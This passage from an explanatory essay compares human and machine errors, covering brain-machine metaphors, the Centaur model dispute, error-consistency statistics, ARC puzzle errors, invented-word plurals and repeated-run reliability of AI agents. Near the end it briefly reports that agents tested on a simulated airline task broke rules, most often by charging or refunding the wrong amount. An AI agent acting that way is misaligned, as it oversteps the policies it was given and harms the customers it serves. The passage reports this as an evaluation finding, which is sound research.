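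Neither of them gave an example of someone explaining a human error in this way, and documented cases are still hard to find. It is easy to imagine someone saying that a friend who made up a date had "hallucinated" it, or that a remark the friend forgot had dropped out of his "context window", the amount of text a model can take into account at once. But people could say such things as a joke, without believing that their friend's memory works like a chatbot. Smee meant his claim about the telegraph literally.

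Descriptions of models in human terms are much easier to find, and Cobb gave one in the same conversation. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which counted three b's in "blueberry". When users objected, it produced replies in which the capital letter, or the b in the middle, counted twice. Cobb said that it "gets very indignant".

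## Whether that history discredits today's comparisons

Writers who list the old machines usually want to draw a lesson from them. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Every age has likened the mind to its newest machine.
2. People later gave up each of these likenesses because it was wrong.
3. Comparing minds with computers or neural networks is another case of the same thing.
4. Today's comparison will therefore probably prove wrong too, and deserves little trust.

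Philosophers of science call a more general version of this argument the pessimistic induction. Scientists have abandoned most of the theories they once accepted, so they will probably abandon today's. The reasoning has some force, just as six failed forecasts are a reason to doubt a forecaster's seventh. But people can accept the record without accepting the conclusion. In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015), Gary Marcus conceded that science has a "poor track record" of comparing brains with the technology of the day, but he still held that the brain is a computer.

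### Which likenesses people gave up

The first premise is exaggerated. Leibniz used his mill to argue against mechanical minds, and Sherrington's loom was probably more than a century out of date. The sceptic can concede this, because the argument works nearly as well with "often" in place of "every age".

The second premise is harder to defend, because the lists contain only failed comparisons. When a comparison with a machine works, people stop thinking of it as a comparison. Hardly anyone who calls the heart a pump thinks of it as a figure of speech, so the lists leave that comparison out.

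Even Descartes's comparison of the nervous system to plumbing has partly survived. Graham points out that neuroscientists still describe ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of a nerve cell, as valves, and that a neuron signals to the next one by squirting chemicals into the gap between them. Descartes was wrong about what the fluid was and what it did. The connection to his idea is also rather loose, since many things resemble a valve.

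The telegraph left something more exact. In the 1850s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how a signal spreads along an undersea telegraph cable, which is a wire with imperfect insulation lying in salt water. A nerve fibre has a core of conducting fluid inside a leaky membrane, and it lies in salty fluid too. If something holds one end of a long fibre at a small steady voltage V₀, the voltage at distance x is

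V(x) = V₀ · exp(−x/λ), where λ = √(rₘ/rᵢ)

Here rₘ is the resistance of a unit length of membrane to leaks, and rᵢ is the resistance of a unit length of the core to current flowing along it. The signal travels further with better insulation or a thicker core. If λ is 1 millimetre, a signal of 10 millivolts falls to 3.7 millivolts after 1 millimetre and 0.5 after 3, which is too fast for it to get from the spine to the big toe.

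Real nerve impulses do reach the end of the fibre, so a fibre must do something that a cable doesn't. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley borrowed the mathematics of signals in wires, according to UC San Diego, and added equations for how the membrane lets charged particles through as the voltage changes. This flow renews the signal along the way. They kept the cable's mathematics only where the physics was the same. The result also helps to explain why signals can fail in multiple sclerosis. Fibres lose their insulation, so more current leaks out and a signal can fade out before it reaches the next place where the fibre would renew it.

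Ramón y Cajal's objection that a telegraph network is too rigid to be a brain still holds, but it doesn't affect the equations that treat a nerve fibre as a leaky cable. People kept that idea after they gave up the idea that the brain is a telegraph office.

### Whether the brain is literally a computer

Another reply is that the third premise is false. If a brain really is a computer, calling it one is literal, like calling a whale a mammal, and the fate of earlier metaphors is irrelevant.

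Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap made this argument in 2022. They defined a computer as "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function", which they think is how computer scientists use the word. They argued that brains qualify because a person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience could carry out the steps of any program. They agreed that brains are nothing like laptops, so in their view the long dispute over the metaphor exists because people use "computer" in two different senses.

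Romain Brette replied in *Brains as Computers* (2022) that a large enough pile of electronic components could "in theory" compute anything if someone wired it correctly, but the pile isn't a computer. For Brette, a computer is something that someone can program, and nobody programs a brain. Evolution doesn't write instructions with a goal in view, and a cat cannot reprogram itself to play chess. In an excerpt from his 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory*, he adds that programming requires a division between the process that runs and the settings a user changes. He finds no such division in the brain, where the connections between neurons change as part of the process.

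Even if it is right, the broad definition doesn't help much in understanding errors. It covers laptops, quantum computers and computers made of DNA, which go wrong in quite different ways, so including brains doesn't explain how brains go wrong. Brette's objection has more consequences, because if a brain has no program, the distinction between a broken part and a bad program doesn't carry over to people. That distinction was the computer's main contribution to explaining error. A language model does have something like Brette's division, because its weights normally stay fixed while it answers, even when it books the wrong date, whereas the same mistake would change a human travel agent slightly.

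Brette also offers an explanation for why the comparison is so tempting. A "computer" was originally a person who did calculations, and engineers gave the machine the same name. They also named its storage "memory" after the human ability. People who then explain human memory by comparing it with a computer's are reversing the original comparison.

### Theories made from tools

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives a more useful account of this history than the sceptic does. In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), he argued that scientists take ideas about the mind from the tools they use to analyse data, and that their colleagues are more likely to accept such an idea once they use the same tool themselves. His main example is statistics.

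Since the nineteenth century, psychologists had explained why people miss faint sounds by supposing that a sound must cross a threshold to be heard. In the 1950s, W. P. Tanner and others replaced this explanation with an analogy to statistics. A statistician using Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's method works out what the data would look like with and without a real effect, then picks a cut-off according to how serious each kind of mistake would be. Tanner proposed that the brain does the same when it decides whether it has heard a sound or only noise. In some unpublished flowcharts, he drew a little statistician at work inside the head.

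The new theory led psychologists to count false alarms, when someone reports a sound that wasn't there, separately from misses, and let them ask what made a person trade one for the other. Raising the threshold on the airline's wrapper involves the same trade, since the wrapper then refuses more good bookings but lets fewer wrong dates through.

Gigerenzer's evidence includes two theories that predate the widespread use of statistical inference in psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published a model that was formally equivalent to Tanner's, but neither he nor his followers interpreted it as describing the mind as a statistician. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik proposed that the mind is an "intuitive statistician", but the method he had in mind was correlation, which a rival camp favoured, and his colleagues mostly rejected the idea. One of them wrote that "Correlation is an instrument of the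 devil". By 1955 more than 80 per cent of experimental articles in leading journals used statistical inference, and theories that treated the mind as a statistician soon caught on. Gigerenzer knew of only one early case of each sort, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

He told a similar story about computers in *How to Explain Behavior?* (2019). Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had been comparing thought to a computer program since the late 1950s, but psychologists widely accepted the comparison only once they had affordable desktop computers of their own. In the 1960s, researchers at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies spent more time debugging and maintaining their computer than doing research with it, so it can't have appealed to them as a model of the mind.

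None of this shows that the theories are false, and Gigerenzer thinks that borrowing from tools can produce good ones. He worries about the assumptions that come with the tool. A puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates the problem. In a city, 85 per cent of the cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A cab causes an accident at night, and a witness who can tell the colours apart 80 per cent of the time says it was Blue. How likely is the witness to be right?

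If each company causes accidents in proportion to its cabs, 15 out of 100 accidents involve Blue cabs, and the witness calls 12 of those Blue. The other 85 involve Green cabs, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of those Blue. So 12 of the 29 "Blue" reports, or 41 per cent, are correct. People's median answer was 80 per cent, which Tversky and Kahneman counted as an error. Gigerenzer objected that 41 per cent is only one of several defensible answers. Someone who treats the two companies as equally likely culprits gets 80 per cent, and a Neyman-Pearson analysis gives anything from 28 to 82 per cent, depending on the assumptions about the witness.

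The objection may not excuse many of the people who said 80, since they could have simply repeated the witness's accuracy. But if psychologists assume that every statistical problem has one right answer, because their textbooks taught it that way, they will find human errors wherever people give a different answer.

### What is different about neural networks

Neural networks are now everyday tools in psychology, so Gigerenzer's account would lead us to expect theories of mind based on them, much as Eagleman predicted. But some of the likeness between networks and people has a known cause. This gives networks one advantage over older machines such as the fountain and the telegraph, which nobody designed to resemble a person.

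Machine learning comes partly from neuroscience. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes how this idea inspired the perceptron, a 1958 learning machine that adjusted its connections according to whether its predictions were right. Later, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cats' brains process visual information in layers, from lines to more complex shapes, and many image classifiers were based on a simplified version of this arrangement.

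Artificial neural networks have only a limited resemblance to brains. A modern network needs between five and eight layers of artificial neurons to match the complexity of a single real one. Real brains also release chemicals that change how whole regions behave, and the neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network". Nor does descent from neuroscience guarantee that a system will make humanlike errors. The digital computer also owes something to McCulloch and Pitts's model of nerve cells, but people don't expect a spreadsheet to make human errors for that reason.

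Training on human writing is a better reason to expect similar errors. If people often write something false, a model that learns to predict their writing will learn to produce it. But this reason covers only what gets into the text. Writing seldom records how tired its author was, and authors correct many of their slips before anyone else sees them. Models also usually get further training after this stage, including the assistants that most people use. Marcel Binz and his colleagues tested the effect of this further training in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), using 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in psychology experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026) report in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that Binz and his colleagues found it made models' behaviour less like people's, whatever the kind or size of model.

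### The dispute over Centaur

Further training can also push a model the other way. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict what people do in psychology experiments, and called the result Centaur. The training material described 160 experiments in words and included 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice wins.

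The team set aside a tenth of the participants for testing, and some experiments that differed from those in the training data. They scored each model by the penalty that developers use in training. Lower is better, and a model that gives two options even odds scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
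| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets for spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines where similar tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A model would score 0.44 if it gave every choice that people actually made a probability of 64 per cent, and 0.56 if it gave each one 57 per cent. In all but one of the experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models, which psychologists had built for one kind of task each. The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack, who wasn't involved, called it "pretty impressive" in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*.

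Other psychologists were much less impressed. Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks that expose human limits. It recalled 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and produced reaction times of one millisecond, according to a report in Science quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025). In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers's team argued that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a theory rules some results out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could have learned that pattern as easily as the true one if the data had contained it.

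Wei Liu and Nai Ding suspected that Centaur was relying on shortcuts. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), they took four tasks on which it did well and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur didn't follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't really understand instructions. That may be so, but the text still showed that the participant wasn't pressing J every time, so a good predictor of that person's choices shouldn't follow the order either.

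Their more telling test removed everything except the choices, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks, perhaps because it had learned patterns such as people's tendency to repeat themselves. But it did better with the full text, and Oh and Gobet found that similar models depend heavily on the text other than the choices. When they replaced what participants had seen and been told with generic placeholders, across 27 experiments, the models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had gained from the extra training and did worse than chance. However, on 18 experiments of unfamiliar kinds, only three of their 14 models beat the best ordinary model they tested. Such models seem to use the right information, but mainly in the kinds of experiment they were trained on.

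In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) make the criticism that matters most for errors. They distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. Suppose someone choosing between two slot machines plays one 50 times, notices that the other now pays better, and plays that one 50 times. After the first turn, a rule that people always repeat their last choice would be wrong only once, at the switch. But if the rule were used to play the game, it would never switch.

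Centaur had this problem to some degree. When the researchers let it play from its own earlier choices and changed which machine had an 80 per cent chance of paying out, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training material, it stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones more often than people did. Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations on other tasks and found that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues repeated one of these tasks and didn't find the human pattern of exploration, so the two teams disagree about how Centaur behaves when it plays from its own earlier choices.

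### From machine to mind, and from mind to machine

Fountains, telegraphs and Centaur were all machines used to explain people. Someone who expects the airline's assistant to make the travel agent's slip is reasoning in the opposite direction, from people, whose errors psychologists have studied for more than a century, to a new machine. The historical argument has almost no bearing on this kind of reasoning, because none of the failures it lists involved predicting a machine's errors from human ones.

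The old comparisons also lasted so long partly because they were hard to check. Descartes could not observe whether animal spirits flowed through a living nerve. Today, a researcher who thinks a language model will say "yolk" when asked for the white of an egg can ask it a thousand times in a morning.

A prediction of this second kind also doesn't require the machine to work like a mind. A recording of someone with a stammer reproduces the stammer, although a loudspeaker has no tongue. In the same way, a language model could repeat a common human error because it learned from people who made it, even if nothing in the model resembles what went on in their heads. Knowing about those people would then help predict the error but would be a poor guide to preventing it, since a remedy such as rest might help them but not the model.

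The history does apply when someone goes beyond predicting an error and explains it, for instance by saying that the assistant "forgot" the date or that its "attention" wandered. These words make a claim about how the machine works sound better supported than it is, for the reason Brette gives. Engineers also use "attention" as the name of a calculation inside the model that sets how much each earlier piece of text counts towards the next, and this calculation has no obvious equivalent of a person's attention wandering.

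Gigerenzer's warning about tools also applies here. Many of the tests that researchers give to models come from psychology and were designed to catch human errors. Such tests are good at showing that a model shares a human weakness but poor at finding weaknesses that no human has. Bowers's team learned something about Centaur's memory by continuing the test to 256 digits, long after any human participant would have given up.

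## Whether models and people fail on the same problems in the same way

Researchers who compare models with people check whether both fail on the same problems and whether they fail in the same way. A teacher who suspects two pupils of copying makes similar checks. The pupils may have got the same questions wrong because the questions were hard, so the teacher also checks whether they gave the same wrong answers. The two checks can give different results. The airline's assistant and the travel agent from Leeds might both have trouble with American forms but write different wrong dates. Or they might go wrong on different forms but swap the day and month whenever they do.

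### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate judges will agree about most things simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which counts only the agreement beyond what the judges' accuracies would produce by chance. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people who rate or classify things:

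κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges count as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Kappa therefore measures only whether they tend to err on the same items. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they err independently, their expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two judges each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, both would be right on 81 pictures and both wrong on one, so the expected agreement is 82 per cent. If they agree on 90 pictures, they share five of their ten errors, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa would be 1 if they shared all ten errors, and slightly negative if they shared none.

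Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two judges are equally accurate, kappa works like a copying rate. We would expect a kappa of 0.44 if the second judge copied the first on 44 per cent of the pictures and judged the rest independently.

This reading is unreliable when the accuracies differ. If the second judge made only one error, and it was one of the first judge's ten, kappa would be just 0.17, even though their errors overlap as much as possible. Kappa is 0 between a judge who is always right and anyone who errs. A low kappa between people and a much more accurate model is therefore weak evidence that different things are hard for them. Kappa is also noisy. Even with 400 pictures, its 95 per cent confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide.

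### Pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers with ten people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, kappa averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.08, so years of improving accuracy had not made classifiers' errors on these pictures more like people's. On silhouettes, however, better classifiers did err more like people.

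Some of this gap came from differences in accuracy, according to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025). Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later, larger comparison and concluded that the gap between people and machines was probably real, but many of the differences between models were too small to trust. Newer models have come closer to people. On *LAION-C* (2025), a more recent set of distorted pictures, kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

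Part of the remaining gap arises because models use fine detail that people can hardly see. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a model that scored 0.28 for agreement with people across 17 sets of pictures, compared with 0.43 for people's agreement with each other. Blurring the pictures before giving them to the model raised its score to 0.37, with no further training. In a fifth of a second, the human eye and the first stages of visual processing pass on mainly coarse detail.

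Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, exactly the human average, and kappa can be higher when accuracies match. Wolff and colleagues think the conflict between accuracy and human likeness is fundamental, because a machine that outperforms people must be using information that they don't.

The human standard also depends on how people are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 models 960 questions about pictures. When people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, kappa between one person and the majority of the others was 0.37. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, it was 0.63. The best models reached about 0.4 with people, which is well below 0.63 but close to 0.37. Someone who had tested people only with the brief view might have concluded that the models erred just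 as people do.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four matched people's errors as consistently as people matched each other's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first, though 80 pictures are too few to rank models precisely. The title makes the result sound starker than it is, because the 30 that fell short had a median consistency score of 78 per cent of the human level.

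### Exam questions

Exams provide the same kind of evidence for language models, with results from far more people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used questions from American medical licensing exams, university admission tests and English reading tests. More than 300 students had answered each medical question. The researchers recorded which of more than 20 models got each question right, used this to work out how hard it was for models, and compared that with how hard it was for students.

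The match was poor. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. The models did slightly better when asked to guess how hard a question would be for students, but their guesses had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulties, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of models that score pupils' short answers, similarly found that the questions on which human markers disagreed were not reliably the ones that models marked badly.

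Models and people are more alike in which wrong answers they choose. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested open models on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When the smallest Qwen model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 52 per cent of the time, and larger models did so up to 59 per cent of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 33 per cent.

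Even at 52 per cent, a model may pick the most common wrong answer only about as often as a student who gets the question wrong. To explain their scoring, Liu and colleagues imagine a question on which 30 per cent of students choose one wrong answer, 20 per cent another and 15 per cent the third. Of the students who got that question wrong, 46 per cent (30/65) picked the most common wrong answer. We would need the same figure for the real questions to know whether models' errors are more or less typical than a student's.

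### Wrong rules rebuilt as programs

A multiple-choice exam limits the errors that anyone can make. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles without answer options, taken from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer square by square.

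In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape out red and all the others blue. The odd shape is also the rightmost one in the first two examples, but not in the third. People's most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red.

The researchers had answers from more than 1,700 people to 800 such puzzles. They gave 400 of the puzzles to two open-weight reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ten times each. They ran GPT-OSS at three settings that control how much it reasons before answering.

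To find out what rule might have produced a wrong answer, they started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They gave this program and the wrong answer to another language model, Google's Gemini, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce the wrong answer. For the puzzle with the odd shape, changing "least common" to "rightmost" would be enough. They then ran every altered program and kept only those that reproduced the wrong answer with at most two squares different.

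This procedure found a program for 49 per cent of people's wrong attempts. The closest program for each error differed from the correct one by fewer than three lines on average, so in these cases people seem to have used a rule quite close to the right one.

The altered programs also tended to be shorter than the correct ones, which suggests that people and models had settled on rules that were too simple. The editing procedure itself favours short programs, because it can remove lines but not add them. To allow for this, the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers and subtracted the shortening they found there. The results for the 400 puzzles that both groups attempted were:

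| | Puzzles solved | Wrong attempts that a program reproduced | Extra shortening (percentage points) | Programs that fitted some examples but not all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 | 33.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 | 14.7% |

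The less GPT-OSS reasoned, the more it oversimplified. LeGris and colleagues compare this with what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for something good enough instead of searching for the best. But accuracy doesn't fully explain how much a solver oversimplifies. People solved far fewer puzzles than Qwen but oversimplified about as much, and they oversimplified less than GPT-OSS did at medium effort, the setting where its accuracy was closest to theirs.

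A few of the "wrong" rules fitted every example and differed from the official rule only on the final grid, so their answers were errors only by the standard of the person who wrote the puzzle. These rules accounted for about 2 per cent of the human errors that the programs reproduced and 7 per cent of Qwen's.

People and models also made the same type of error most often, basing a decision on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This type accounted for 45 per cent of the human errors that the programs reproduced. On the 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models sometimes got wrong, it accounted for 64 per cent of Qwen's errors and between 43 and 62 per cent of GPT-OSS's. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the errors into types. When the researchers planted 148 errors of known types, the whole procedure identified the type correctly for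 65 to 76 per cent of them.

Next, they tested whether a classifier could tell human errors from machine errors, using only the operations that each altered program had gained or lost. They gave it pairs of errors on the same puzzle, in effect, and measured how often it rated the machine's error as the more machine-like. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Depending on the type of classifier, the scores were:

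- 0.65 to 0.69 for all the models together
- 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS at low and medium effort, which solved fewer puzzles than people
- 0.57 to 0.63 for Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, which solved more

The last range was not reliably better than guessing, although there were some differences between the errors. Models were two or three times as likely as people to add unnecessary arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring. But the more accurate models made only 240 errors in total on the shared puzzles, and counting operations describes a rule only crudely. A better classifier with more errors to learn from might distinguish the models' errors from people's.

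People and models mostly found different puzzles hard, though. The rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, much lower than between the models themselves. But when people and the accurate models failed on the same puzzle, they often failed in similar ways. The exam results are consistent with this.

### What the puzzle study left out

About half of the errors matched no program. Some may have come from rules more complicated than the right one, which the editing procedure could hardly reproduce, and others may have followed no rule. A matching program is also only a possible explanation, because it describes a rule that would give the wrong answer but not how anyone arrived at that answer.

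The researchers wanted to study faulty reasoning, so they first removed 18 per cent of people's wrong attempts. These included blank grids, copies of grids in the puzzle, and answers with no more than two wrong squares, which they attributed mainly to misplaced clicks. Someone who knows the rule but clicks on the wrong square has made a slip, in Reason's sense, so the study provides little evidence about slips.

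The models' near misses deserve more attention than they got. On the same puzzles, near misses made up 4 per cent of people's wrong attempts but 11 per cent of Qwen's wrong grids. Qwen doesn't use a mouse, so its near misses can't be misclicks. It may have worked out the right rule and then miscopied a square, which would look very much like a slip, or its rule may have been slightly wrong.

The comparison also left out a kind of failure that was hardly possible for participants. At high effort, GPT-OSS failed 1,153 times, but in 411 of those cases (more than a third) it produced no usable grid to compare, because it ran out of space while reasoning or wrote something that the researchers' software couldn't read as a grid.

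### Plurals of invented words

Slips are easier to see in a simpler task. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested people and six models on the plurals of invented words. An item might begin "Yesterday a sottle appeared in my garden," and the answer would be "sottles". The test covered 30 words in each of four languages, with 40 native speakers of each language.

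Apart from BERT, an older model that got nearly everything wrong, the models were about as accurate as people overall. They were more accurate than people in English, where Mistral's model got every word right and people averaged 85 per cent.

People and models made some of the same errors. Asked for the plural of "sungus", both sometimes answered "sungi", on the pattern of "fungi", when the researchers wanted "sunguses". Both also wrote "lutys" for "luties". In Catalan, both often wrote the plural of "fronja" as "fronjes", without the spelling change that makes it "fronges".

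Pantelidou and colleagues report other errors only from people. People mistyped words, as in "macumber" for "mucumbers", and sometimes replaced an invented word with the real one it resembled, such as "fomputer" with "computer". A few typed "yes" or "more". However, the sample of model answers also includes stray words such as "tree" and "child", which probably came from BERT.

Writing "computer" for "fomputer" looks like a strong habit intrusion. Surprisingly, the models seem to have copied the unfamiliar word faithfully, although "computer" must be vastly more common in their training text. But with only 30 short items in each language, the test would probably have missed a model that made such a slip once in a thousand words. The difference in typing errors is less surprising, because models don't type with fingers.

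### Whether model errors cluster

In an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders wrote that AI errors come "without any clustering around particular topics". This is probably wrong if taken literally.

The invented words are one piece of evidence that errors cluster. With BERT excluded, the models made significantly more errors in Catalan than in English or Spanish. Pantelidou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of Catalan text available for training. Their explanation is tentative because they had only four languages and used the number of speakers in place of figures for the training data, which they didn't have. The errors cluster in Catalan whether or not the explanation is right. A language isn't quite a topic, but a manager could still use the result by checking the airline assistant's Catalan bookings first.

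Errors also clustered on particular ARC puzzles. After the researchers' filtering, Qwen had 575 errors from ten attempts at each of 400 puzzles. If these had been spread at random, about 315 puzzles would have had at least one error, but only 145 did. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays gives a theoretical reason to expect clusters, because it implies that false answers will be most common for facts that appear only once in the training text. The altered riddles also produced errors where a question closely resembled a famous one.

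The results on picture questions partly support Schneier and Sanders. Kang and colleagues found that models' errors were spread across many questions. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly when they could take their time, there were only two that at least nine of the 11 strongest models got wrong. By contrast, three of the ten sets of questions, which often involved small details in large pictures, accounted for 76 per cent of the cases where people were wrong and a strong model was right. But this is partly because people were limited by the size of the screen and couldn't zoom in. And if different models' errors cluster in different places, the errors of all 11 together will look scattered.

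The evidence better fits a weaker version of the claim, that model errors cluster, but often not where people would expect from their experience of each other. In the plurals test, people did worst in English, where models did very well, and models did worst in Catalan, where people got 91 per cent right. The weak correlations for exams and puzzles suggest the same. A manager who checked only the bookings that a human agent would find difficult could miss many of the assistant's errors, but could learn where to look by keeping a record of its errors.

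None of these studies set out to test the claim. A proper test would sort a large number of everyday questions into topics in advance, then give them all to a model. Suppose there were 20 topics with 200 questions each, and the model got 5 per cent wrong. If its errors were unrelated to topic, nearly every topic would have between 4 and 16 errors. A topic with 40 errors would be clear evidence of a cluster.

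The same people would also have to answer questions on every topic, which would take them days. Averages over a crowd aren't enough, because if one person is bad at calculus and another at history, the crowd may look equally good at both. Schneier and Sanders's claim is about individuals, who make one calculus mistake and then another. To compare a model with individuals, researchers need to know how strongly one error on a topic predicts the next for each person and each model.

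## Whether an error recurs when the same question is asked again

Suppose that two language models answer the same ten questions. Model A always gets the same eight right and the same two wrong. Model B has an 80 per cent chance of getting any of the questions right, however often someone asks it. Both average 80 per cent, and the difference appears only when someone asks each question several times, here five:

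| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Questions right in all five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Questions right in at least one of the five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Questions right by majority vote of the five runs | 80% | 94% |

If B is asked the same question five times, its chance of answering correctly every time is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, and its chance of answering wrongly every time is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A repeats its errors, as the faulty date routine does, while B's errors are intermittent, like slips.

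Pass@5 is the relevant measure when something can recognise a right answer, as when a programmer asks for five versions of a program and keeps one that passes the tests. An airline can't issue five tickets and keep the right one, so it should care more about pass^5. A is also easier to manage than B, because if the airline knew which two requests in ten A gets wrong, it could send those to a human agent.

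Voting helps B because its errors are scattered, so the right answer usually wins. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60 per cent, the majority answer from five runs will be right only 32 per cent of the time.

### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues condense repeated runs into a single number, outcome consistency:

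C = (1/T) · Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. A task at which the agent always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one at which it succeeds half the time contributes 0. Model A scores 1 and model B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

With only a few runs, luck makes systems look more consistent than they are. Over five runs, B would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0. The first version of the team's formula produced scores that were too low, according to the team's results website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. That version gave a score of 0 to every task unless all the runs had the same outcome. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the team corrected it.

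The formula depends only on whether each run succeeds or fails, so an agent that books a different wrong date in each of five runs counts as perfectly consistent.

### Fifteen agents, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including booking changes and refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it.

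Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The team considers this low, because agents often fail at tasks they have shown they can do. The scores look better when compared with models A and B. One agent with an accuracy of 80.0 per cent scored 0.85, whereas we would expect 0.49 from B. However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well. The least accurate agent, which succeeded only 16.7 per cent of the time, scored 0.80, mainly because it kept failing at the same tasks.

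Agents usually chose similar types of action in each run but performed them in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs can differ more. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily with task difficulty, depending on the model. Rabanser and colleagues had thought that it might be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, since agents should nearly always succeed at easy tasks and nearly always fail at hard ones.

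Rewording the instructions caused more trouble than broken tools or changed data formats, which most agents handled well. To an engineer this is odd, since a customer's wording seems a much smaller disturbance than a tool that stops responding. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Their stated confidence also matched their success rates more closely, but it wasn't always better at separating successes from failures. Overall, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

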